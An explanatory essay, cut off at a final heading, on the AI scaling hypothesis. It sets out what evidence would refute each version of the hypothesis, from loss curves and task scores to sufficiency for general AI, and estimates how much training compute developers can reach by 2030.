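# Testing the scaling hypothesis: what would refute each version

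## What the scaling hypothesis is and what it means to test it

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that AI systems become more capable mainly when developers use similar methods to train larger models on more data with more computing power. The strongest version is that doing this will lead to general intelligence. The name covers several separate claims, some about a number that researchers measure during training and others about what machines will be able to do. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against another.

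Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, set out the idea in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, prompted by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that May. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and worked in much the same way. Branwen had suspected that the gains from size would be fading by about 100 billion parameters, but they were not. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Branwen took this as support for an old view among neural-network researchers that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience at enormous scale.

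Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, trace the hypothesis partly to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat programs with human expertise built in, as happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. They add that the basic algorithms of deep learning existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with bigger datasets and faster chips. Researchers had meanwhile been measuring how error falls with scale, work that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) traces back to 1993. A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted curves to this relationship in language models and found that error fell smoothly as scale increased.

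### Compute, loss and the curve that joins them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Kaplan and colleagues use the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is roughly a trillion operations per token for GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. The total is about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 300 billion training tokens.

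Most of this work is pretraining. The model starts with random parameters, predicts the next token of a real text, and adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. It repeats this over a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes it as average surprise, and one short sentence is enough to compute it.

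Suppose a language model is tested on "The soup is cold", with each word counted as one token. It gives "The" a probability of 1/8 as the opening word, "soup" 1/64 after "The", "is" 1/2 after "The soup", and "cold" 1/4 after "The soup is". The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 3, 6, 1 and 2 bits, and their average, 3 bits per token, is the model's loss. A model that gave "cold" a probability of 1/2 instead would have a lower, and therefore better, loss of 2.75. Researchers compute the loss on text kept out of training, because a model could otherwise do well by memorising.

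Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats; 3 bits are about 2.08 nats. Others report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. The model above has a perplexity of 8, meaning that its average uncertainty equals that of a choice among eight equally likely words. Mixing the units causes mistakes. For example, Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats is about 2.3, so the reduction is about a quarter.

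Branwen links better next-word prediction to intelligence by arguing that the easy gains run out. A program with no knowledge of the language needs 8 bits for each character of text. Learning which letters are common lowers that to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. People need about 0.7. To close the last part of the gap, a model has to keep track of who in a story is dead, or learn that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. This knowledge barely lowers the average (always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" reduces it by less than 0.02 bits per character), so a small drop in loss could reflect a large gain in understanding. Branwen admits that the argument had felt like a magic trick and had never convinced him before GPT-3. A model might need more text than exists, or might use its capacity on surface facts and never learn to reason.

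Training also includes post-training, a later stage that shapes how the model uses what it has learned, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Post-training can improve a model's ability without changing its pretraining loss, so a more capable model is not by itself evidence that larger-scale pretraining made it so. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that had equal pretraining loss and whose parameters anyone can download. Their scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over to the leading closed models.

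A scaling law is a fitted formula that ties loss to scale. The general form, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

L = E + A · C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute (the same form works for the number of parameters or the amount of data). E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It exists because text is not fully predictable. Even a perfect reader cannot be sure that "cold" will follow "The soup is". A is the excess loss over E when C equals one unit, and the exponent a sets how quickly that excess shrinks as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues left E out, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Later researchers added E because it improved the fit, and *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives the usual interpretation of E as the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text.

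The formula that Branwen applied to GPT-3 has no floor on the loss, an A of 2.57 and an exponent of 0.048, with compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, it gives the loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute gives 1.24, a reduction of 28%, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times more. The formula therefore predicts diminishing returns from added compute, and they count against it only if the measured loss lies above the curve.

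### What counts as a test

Suppose a gardener believes that more plant feed means more tomatoes.

The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable, and therefore scientific, if some possible observation would contradict it. A gardener's belief that feeding "does the plants good" fails this test, because a heavy crop confirms it, and after a light one the gardener can say that the crop would have been even lighter without feeding. The claim that twice the feed will give at least a fifth more tomatoes by weight before September passes, because the harvest could fall short. Popper also wanted predictions to be risky, meaning that they could easily turn out false if the theory were wrong. Predicting that fed plants will bear some tomatoes is not risky, since unfed plants do too.

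Popper's model of a scientific theory was Einstein's relativity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Relativity implied that massive bodies bend light towards them, which the physics of the day made very unlikely, and the observations of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper thought Freud's psychoanalysis could explain any human behaviour and so predicted none. He added that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Researchers can meet this condition with a scaling law by fitting the curve on small models and writing down the loss it predicts for a far larger one before training it.

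Suppose September comes and the crop is no bigger. The gardener need not give up the belief about feed, because the prediction also assumed that the kitchen scales work, that the bag was labelled correctly, and that the plants had no blight. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued that a hypothesis can never be tested without them, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

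It can be right to blame an auxiliary assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the case of Uranus, whose orbit did not fit Newton's mechanics. Astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit did not fit either, they tried the same approach and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit with general relativity.

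Scaling laws depend on auxiliary assumptions. The compute law of Kaplan and colleagues holds for a model of the best size for its budget, with enough data and a small enough batch (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments). They estimate that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty. If a very large model misses its predicted loss, that result alone doesn't show whether the law is wrong or the developers ran short of text.

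Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offered the most useful answer to the problem of telling a Neptune from a Vulcan. He judged a whole series of theories over time, which he called a research programme. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters will not give up, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Lakatos accepted such adjustments, but he called a programme progressive only if each new version predicted something that nobody expected and some of those predictions came true. A programme that produces no new predictions, or only false ones, is degenerating.

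A gardener who believes that more feed produces a bigger crop might blame a poor harvest on acid soil. If the gardener then predicts that a test strip will show the acidity, and that lime and feed together will raise next summer's crop, and both predictions hold, the explanation has gained support of its own. If the gardener blames the soil this year, the weather next year and the seed the year after, always once the crop is in, the explanations only protect the belief about feed from refutation. *Imre Lakatos* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Lakatos's own examples, which were Newton's programme, which Halley used to predict when and where a comet would return, and Marxism, whose followers explained only afterwards why the first socialist revolution had come in backward Russia. Lakatos treated the difference as a matter of degree and thought that a declining programme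 could recover. On that view, the performance of a single model neither refutes nor establishes the scaling hypothesis.

### What depends on the answer

OpenAI built itself around the hypothesis. According to Branwen, it began as a nonprofit funded by donations, then created a for-profit arm to raise investment for computing power. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has described the early conviction that deep learning improves predictably with scale as a "religious level belief". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the approach, quotes the remark in *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss*, and holds that scaling laws are regularities that may stop, not laws of physics. In *A new AI scaling law shell game*, he argues that almost the entire generative AI boom has rested on the promise of predicting performance from data, parameters and compute.

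Some forecasts also depend on the scaling hypothesis. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the falling price of hardware to predict that affordable machines with enough computing power to rival a human would arrive in the 2020s. That is a forecast about AI only if computing power was the main thing missing. Safety policy may come to depend on the hypothesis as well. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and use the measure to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published its own figures for 13 models, which *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses. If loss is a poor guide to what models can do, standards based on it would miss some of the danger.

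Each camp accuses the other of never admitting it was wrong. Branwen complained in 2020 that eminent researchers had spent years explaining why brute force could not work, and that hardly any of them had admitted the mistake. He asked those who were still sure: "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" Marcus makes a similar complaint about scaling's advocates. In November 2024 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, spoke of "the emergence of a new scaling law", this one for the computing power a model uses while answering. Marcus saw this as a shell game in which a new law replaced the old one. Lakatos would have asked what unexpected result the new law predicted, and whether that prediction came true.

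## The versions of the hypothesis and what each one rules out

Nadella's law for answering and Kaplan and colleagues' law for training could each fail without the other failing. The same is true of five common claims about training alone: that loss will keep falling along a predictable curve, that scores on named tasks will rise predictably, that larger models do better at every task, that new abilities will keep appearing, and that scaling known methods is enough to reach general AI. For example, someone can accept that loss will keep falling and still think that general AI needs a new idea.

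### Two meanings of "weak" and "strong"

Writers often sort these claims into a weak hypothesis and a strong one, but they draw the line in different places. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen's strong hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. Under the weak hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, general intelligence also needs enormous networks, but researchers must still "find the right algorithms", in effect rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. Branwen guessed that this would take DeepMind another decade or two.

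Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's weak hypothesis is only that a model's error falls as a power law of compute. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. A DeepMind researcher in 2020 could have accepted their weak hypothesis and still thought OpenAI's plan hopeless. A series of models whose errors matched the power law perfectly would confirm their weak hypothesis, but would hardly help anyone choose between Branwen's weak and strong hypotheses, since both predict that larger networks learn better.

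### The loss version

The loss version says that loss keeps falling along a predictable curve as training compute grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this curve as a power law with a floor. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The prediction could easily have been wrong, but it was accurate.

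A properly trained model whose loss lies above the curve by more than a stated margin would refute the loss version. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the claim is easy to falsify, because loss might stop falling as compute grows. They expect an exponent between 0.1 and 0.35 in one passage and between 0.07 and 0.35 in another. But Branwen applied an exponent of 0.048 to GPT-3, which is below both ranges. Taken literally, their version had already failed when they wrote it, even though GPT-3's loss matched the earlier curve. Exponents vary with the data and with how researchers measure scale, so a fair test needs a curve for one kind of text rather than a range for deep learning as a whole.

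The measure needs the same care, because different tokenisers (the rules that cut text into tokens), datasets and training methods give different scores, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. A company that changed its tokeniser between two models could create a bend in the curve or hide one.

Researchers also have to set the floor beforehand. Suppose they train three models, each with a thousand times the compute of the one before, and measure losses of 2, 1.5 and 1.3. If they had assumed a floor of 1, the excess over the floor would have halved from 1 to 0.5, and they would have expected it to halve again, giving a loss of 1.25. The third model's loss is higher than that. But a floor of about 1.17 fits all three losses exactly, because the excess then shrinks by 60% each time. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so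 it can fit any three losses whose decline is slowing, provided each model uses the same multiple of the previous one's compute. The revised curve gains support only if it also predicts the next model's loss, which should be 1.22.

### The task-score and all-tasks versions

The task-score version says that scores on named tasks, which most people care about more than loss, rise predictably with scale. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a law directly from training FLOP to benchmark accuracy and concludes that accuracy "scales predictably with training compute". Much like the loss version, this version would be refuted if a larger model missed the score that researchers had written down for it beforehand.

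Developers have more ways to change the result here, though. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift task scores substantially. A developer whose model fell short could therefore keep post-training it until it reached the predicted score, and the curve would appear to have held. To prevent this, the test has to fix the whole training recipe in advance, along with the task, the prompt and the scoring rule.

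A score can also be predictable without improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that scores on some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. It describes a neural network trained to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the forecasts had an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. This makes scores more predictable, but correctly forecasting that a score will get worse doesn't support the scaling hypothesis. The task-score version has to state that scores go up, by how much, and how large an error would count against it, since a claim that allows an error of two points is much easier to refute than one that allows ten.

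The all-tasks version extends the claim to every task, or to every task in a stated class. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI systems given more compute and more training tasks get predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". Amodei runs Anthropic and co-wrote the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Branwen had made the claim more bluntly in 2020, writing that "everything gets better as it gets larger".

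Branwen's wording is easier to refute, because one task on which larger models do worse would be enough. Amodei's "essentially" allows an unspecified number of exceptions. The mention of training tasks makes the claim even harder to refute, since a developer can add training for a lagging skill, and any improvement may owe little to scale. To test the all-tasks version, someone has to specify the tasks, or a rule for choosing them, before training starts, and state how many failures would refute it.

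The range of compute that the claim covers also affects what would refute it. OpenAI mentions a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which scores had fallen as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Whether that task counts against the claim depends on where the range ends.

### The new-abilities version

The new-abilities version is that further scale will bring new abilities, but it doesn't specify which ones or when. Branwen asked in 2020 what a model with a hundred or a thousand times GPT-3's compute could do, and said he did not know and knew of nobody who did. Pachocki came closer to a prediction in November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's evaluation text, but he does not specify which capabilities. When OpenAI published its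 losses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, said in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that a claim of this kind cannot be tested. They start with what they call the compression hypothesis, which is related to Branwen's argument about prediction and understanding. According to this hypothesis, a model has to learn compact regularities to predict unseen text well, and these may amount to a simulation of whatever produced the text. There is some evidence for this, including a finding that a model playing the board game Othello builds an internal picture of the board and uses it to choose moves.

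The loss curve alone cannot settle whether this happens in general. So Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the loss claim falsifiable but "uninteresting", because refuting it would matter little if lower loss had no connection with ability. That is a bit harsh, since they also describe how engineers use the curves to choose model and dataset sizes. But even Pachocki cares about loss because of what he thinks it reveals about ability.

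For the claim about abilities, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin borrow a definition of emergence from a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. An emergent ability appears sharply, going from almost nothing to nearly full performance, and nobody can easily predict when it will appear. (Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sharpness can be an artefact of how researchers score the task.) Because of this unpredictability, no observation can contradict the claim. If a larger model can suddenly do algebra, its developers can count that as a success for the theory. If it can't, they can say that algebra will come at the next size, or that some other ability has arrived which nobody thought to test. The claim is reduced to the premise that larger models may do new things. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin compare this with the work of psychologists who also speak of emergence, but who begin with abilities that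 people are known to have and try to explain how simple units could produce them. Those explanations can turn out wrong.

Even if the ability were named, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin would still have doubts, because a test also has to measure that ability. Commentators had credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 with an IQ of 100. In people, an IQ score is meaningful because it correlates with performance on many other mental tasks, and the models' scores lacked those correlations. Tests of whether an animal can work out what others believe or want raise a similar problem. Such tests agree with one another in humans and other great apes, and evolution could explain this, since apes have to cooperate and compete. Nobody has a comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin do not conclude that machines lack intelligence, and they point out that things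 were hot and cold before anyone had a thermometer. They ask for a theory of which abilities to expect and why, several ways of scoring each task, and preregistration, which means recording predictions and the planned analysis before running the experiment.

Their argument does not reach a claim that names the ability and the scale in advance, and they do not say that it does. Their verdict is on the strong hypothesis "in its current guise". A year earlier, OpenAI had already registered predictions of the kind they ask for, on a set of programming problems called HumanEval. It put aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its results from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, using the formula

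−(average log of the pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve the problem, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the pass rate approaches 100%. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one, which shows that the claim can be falsified.

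A defender of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin could reply that OpenAI was not predicting a new ability. OpenAI's method cannot handle a pass rate of zero, so it used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts. OpenAI therefore predicted how much better GPT-4 would be at problems smaller models could already sometimes solve. A new ability was most likely to show up among the 15 hardest problems, and OpenAI made no prediction for those. I think the reply succeeds only for the new-abilities version, because HumanEval shows that the task-score version is testable but not whether the new-abilities version is.

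*The Scaling Hypothesis* contains a bolder forecast. Judging by eye from the published graphs, Branwen wrote that WinoGrande, a test of common sense in working out what a pronoun refers to, "would fall by 10t parameters", meaning ten trillion. Branwen did not say what score would count as the test falling. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4, up from 81.6% for GPT-3.5, but did not disclose the size of either model in its report. Without a threshold and a parameter count, nobody can tell from those scores whether Branwen was right.

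A forecaster could also test the new-abilities version without predicting exactly which abilities will appear. The forecaster could list fifty tasks on which the best current models do no better than guessing, and predict that a model with a hundred times their compute will score above 80% on at least ten. The prediction fails if the model reaches that score on only nine. Predicting the exact abilities, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin demand, would make the test more informative, but falsifiability does not require it. Their worry about validity still applies, because a model could score high on HumanEval without being a good programmer. It applies less where the result has value in itself, as with a proof of an open problem, whose correctness does not depend on what anyone thinks mathematical ability is in a machine.

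### The sufficiency version

The sufficiency version says that scaling known methods is enough to reach general AI. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei what the scaling hypothesis now was. Amodei said he still held the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" he wrote down in 2017. It says that clever new techniques matter very little compared with the amount of compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

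The objective leaves more room for dispute than anything else on that list. Amodei counts both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as objectives that scale. If developers invent another kind of training next year and it works, his supporters can call it one more such objective and his critics can call it the missing idea. Researchers therefore have to decide which methods count as known before the test begins. Amodei's definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* doesn't settle this, because it allows for a different architecture and different training. A system built that way would fulfil his forecast without showing that known methods were enough.

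Amodei's date makes the claim much easier to test, but the forecast also needs to specify an amount of compute. He allows about 5% for disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and about another 5% for doubts about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If the ten years pass without the chips arriving, the hypothesis will remain untested. If the compute arrives but the geniuses do not, the failure will be strong evidence against the hypothesis, because only the doubt about hard-to-check tasks could otherwise explain it.

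*Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses "scaling hypothesis" for the related claim that a large enough dataset would contain every correlation in every environment, so a model's designers would not need to build in principles about what stays the same across environments. The paper objects that the world keeps producing new environments. The claim is also hard to test because no real dataset covers every environment, so a defender can always blame a failure on missing data.

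### Six meanings of "scaling breaks down"

Critics of scaling can be just as vague. Leon Lang, in *Leon Lang's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, complained that people who say "scaling breaks down" mean one of six very different things:

1. Loss no longer follows a straight line when researchers subtract the floor and plot the excess against scale on logarithmic axes.
2. The line stays straight, but performance on useful tasks does not improve.
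3. Performance improves, but so slowly that it makes more economic sense to do something else.
4. One of these problems persists even with synthetic data (text written by models) or other data of higher quality.
5. Neither pretrained models, nor reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, nor agents that operate a computer gain anything reasonable from more scale.
6. Nothing that developers can scale up in the next two or three years will succeed well enough to justify the next generation of computing clusters, at about $100 billion.

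A bend in the loss curve would count against the loss version. If the curve stayed straight but task scores didn't improve, that would count against the task-score version. The sufficiency version would also be doubtful, at least for the methods on Lang's list, if pretrained models, reasoning models and agents all stopped gaining from scale.

In reply, Noosphere89, another member of the forum, took the scaling thesis to mean that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important jobs. On that definition, a failure that persists with better data, a failure across every kind of model, or a failure to justify the next clusters would each falsify it. Among the other readings, Noosphere89 ranked uneconomically slow improvement as the strongest evidence against the thesis, followed by no improvement on tasks and then a bent loss curve.

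Putting the bent curve last makes sense if jobs are what matter. Branwen also cautioned elsewhere in Lang's thread that a bend often means only that someone chose a training setting badly. The rest of Noosphere89's ranking is harder to defend. It treats slow improvement as stronger evidence against the thesis than no improvement, without explaining why. If the thesis is that scale makes AI better at jobs, a lack of improvement contradicts it directly, while slow improvement is consistent with it.

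The readings about cost test an economic claim, not a claim about ability. Concorde's retirement in 2003 didn't show that aircraft cannot exceed the speed of sound. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes the point with the small exponents in the curves of Kaplan and colleagues. The loss version can be exactly right even if scaling is a poor use of money. Noosphere89's own reply says that a failure to justify the next clusters would mean much longer timelines "unless governments fund a massive AI effort". Such funding could get a cluster built without changing what a model trained on it would be able to do.

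A company's finances can also determine whether it scales up. Amodei is about as confident in scaling as anyone, yet Fortune (2026) reported that he was holding back on spending because even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. If Anthropic declined to build a $100 billion cluster, we could infer something about its revenue forecasts but very little about the scaling hypothesis.

The difference between the versions mattered in practice at the end of 2024, amid reports that scaling was "hitting a wall." Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he said the wider claim was false, because OpenAI's o3 showed that developers could also scale the compute a model uses after training (quoted in Willison, 2024). These positions are consistent, because a slowdown in one method does not mean that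 every method has stalled.

### What would refute each version

Lorec replied to Lang that people who claim "scaling works" should be held to the same standard of precision as people who claim it has broken down. The table shows what that standard would require for each version.

| Version | A source that states it | What would refute it | What must be fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: loss keeps falling along a predictable curve | OpenAI, for GPT-4 | A properly trained model has a loss above the curve by more than the stated margin | Test text and tokeniser; the curve, including its floor; range of compute; margin |
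| Task-score: scores on named tasks rise predictably | *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* | A larger model's score misses the prediction by more than the stated margin | Task, prompt and scoring rule; training recipe, including post-training; range of compute; margin |
| All-tasks: more scale improves every task of a stated class | Amodei | Larger models do no better on a task in the class, or on more tasks than the claim allows | List of tasks or rule for choosing them; number of exceptions; range of compute |
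| New-abilities: further scale brings new abilities | *The Scaling Hypothesis* | Nothing, until someone names the abilities and the scale; after that, a model of that scale that lacks them | The abilities, or a list and a number; test and pass mark; amount of compute or level of loss |
| Sufficiency: scaling known methods is enough for general AI | Amodei, interviewed by Patel | Developers spend the stated compute on the listed methods and do not have general AI by the date | List of known methods; definition of general AI; amount of compute; date |

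## The reply "not enough scale yet" and why a compute budget matters

Advocates of the sufficiency version often don't say how much compute they have in mind. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, wrote that "some amount of scaling can get us to transformative AI", meaning AI that could automate most cognitive labour. If the next model can't do that, anyone who holds this view can reply that it was too small. That may well be true, but unless they specify an amount of compute, they can give the same reply after every failure, however large the model.

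### Claims with and without a budget

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and the result falls short of general intelligence. That is evidence that 10^26 FLOP is not enough. But no number of such failures could refute the claim that some amount is enough, or prove the critic's claim that no amount is, because there is always a larger amount that nobody has tried. A single success would prove the first claim and refute the second.

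The claim that 10^29 FLOP will be enough by the end of 2030 is false if someone trains a model with that much compute in time and it fails. If the model succeeds, the critic who said that 10^29 would not be enough is wrong. If nobody trains one, the claim about compute remains untested, as Amodei's forecast would if the chips never arrived.

A compute budget alone doesn't make the claim refutable. An advocate might accept that one run of 10^29 FLOP failed but say that some other way of using the compute would have worked, which is why the claim also needs its list of known methods. Or the advocate might say that the model has the ability and some other prompt would bring it out. As Branwen points out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, samples of a model's text can show that it has a piece of knowledge but not that it lacks it. He gives the example of GPT-3, which became markedly better at adding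 five-digit numbers when people wrote them with commas. That was a fair defence of the model, because he named the change and anyone could check it. But the claim also needs a limit on the number of prompts, because without one an advocate can always blame the prompt for a failure, just as they can always blame the model's size if there is no limit on compute.

Critics cannot prove that no amount of scale is enough by counting failures. To argue for it, they have to identify something that a model needs and more scale cannot supply. In Patel's essay, which is mostly a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic, the Skeptic says that no amount of jet fuel will get an aeroplane to the moon. Everyone accepts this, though nobody has tried every quantity of fuel, because a jet engine needs air and there is none in space.

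The Skeptic's best argument is about how models learn. Training changes a model through many small adjustments, whereas a child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system sees the night sky differently at once. This is the right kind of argument, but it shows only that models learn inefficiently, not that enough small adjustments couldn't produce the same understanding.

### What more compute buys under the GPT-3 formula

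The reply "not enough scale yet" comes easily partly because the loss curves are so shallow. Under the formula that Branwen used for GPT-3, loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), a thousand times more compute lowers the loss only from 1.73 to 1.24. Turning the formula round gives the compute that a lower loss would take:

new compute ÷ old compute = (old loss ÷ new loss)^(1/0.048)

The exponent on the right is about 20.8, so halving the loss would require multiplying compute by 2^20.8, or about 1.9 million. Branwen got 2.2 million because he rounded half of GPT-3's loss down to 0.86, which lowered the target loss by less than 1% but raised the compute estimate by nearly a fifth.

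Larger errors in the predicted loss throw off the compute estimate far more. Suppose an advocate expects an ability to appear once the loss reaches 1.0, and it really appears at 0.9. Under this formula, the advocate has underestimated the compute by a factor of nine. So someone who predicts success at one scale, sees a failure, and then asks for ten times more compute may be sincere. But if a 10% error in the loss is enough to excuse a ninefold error in the compute, the excuse is very easy to make, and the only protection is to fix the compute budget beforehand.

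The 2020 formula has no floor on loss. If the floor for this text were 0.9, no amount of scale would halve GPT-3's loss, and "not enough scale yet" would be the wrong explanation for failing to do so. Fitting a floor is therefore one of the few ways a finite set of experiments can support a claim about every amount of compute. The support is limited because the floor is itself an extrapolation, and a larger model's loss may fall below it. A critic would also still have to connect the floor on loss to what the models can do.

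### How much compute developers can spend

Branwen wanted the halving figure because he guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person predicting the same text. In 2020, he estimated that closing this gap would cost around $10 trillion, and that someone would reach that scale in 2027 if the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months. He called the extrapolation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the doubling to stop. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that growth since 2020 has slowed to about fivefold a year, compared with more than elevenfold at the earlier rate. The largest training run Epoch lists, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Branwen's target.

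In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the same step in scale as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The estimate comes from four separate limits:

| Limit by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
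| Power, across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (delays within each training step) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power is likely to be the first limit. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and a cluster that drew 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed from 5,000 times Llama's to about 200 times, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States were then drawing about 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI's later *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimated 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030 and warned that this much growth might not be possible.

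Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, instead extended the existing trend. It arrived at about 10^29 FLOP, on a cluster costing about $200 billion. The 2026 supply figures show no sudden stop. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months.

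Patel's Skeptic demands far more than this. He says that "handwavy" scaling curves imply 10^35 FLOP for a model that can write a scientific paper, by which Patel meant a text of that length that readers could not tell from a human's. That is about five billion times GPT-4's compute. If data and parameters grow in equal proportion, as is the usual rule, the data must grow by the square root of that, or about 70,000 times, which is close to the Skeptic's claimed 100,000-fold shortage. The next table compares his figure with the others. The last column applies the 2020 formula as if all the compute went into pretraining, so it shows roughly how shallow the curve is but does not estimate any real model's loss.

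| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Loss under the 2020 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 | 1.22 |
| Feasible by 2030, 2024 estimate | 2 × 10^29 | 640,000 | 0.91 |
| Half of GPT-3's loss | 5.9 × 10^29 | 1.9 million | 0.87 |
| The Skeptic's requirement | 10^35 | 320 billion | 0.49 |

Halving GPT-3's loss would take about three times the compute of the feasible run, which is within the uncertainty of the estimate. The Skeptic's requirement is 500,000 times the feasible run and 500 times the most generous limit. If training runs grew after 2030 only as fast as chip sales grow now, nobody would reach it until the mid-2040s.

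The Skeptic's number, though, assumes a 2023 model that improves through more pretraining. He also says nobody had shown that reinforcement learning adds to a model's underlying abilities, which is hard to maintain now that reasoning models exist. *AI in 2030* credits reinforcement learning with breakthrough results on several benchmarks. A requirement calculated for pretraining may therefore be far too high for other training methods.

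### How a ceiling makes the claim testable

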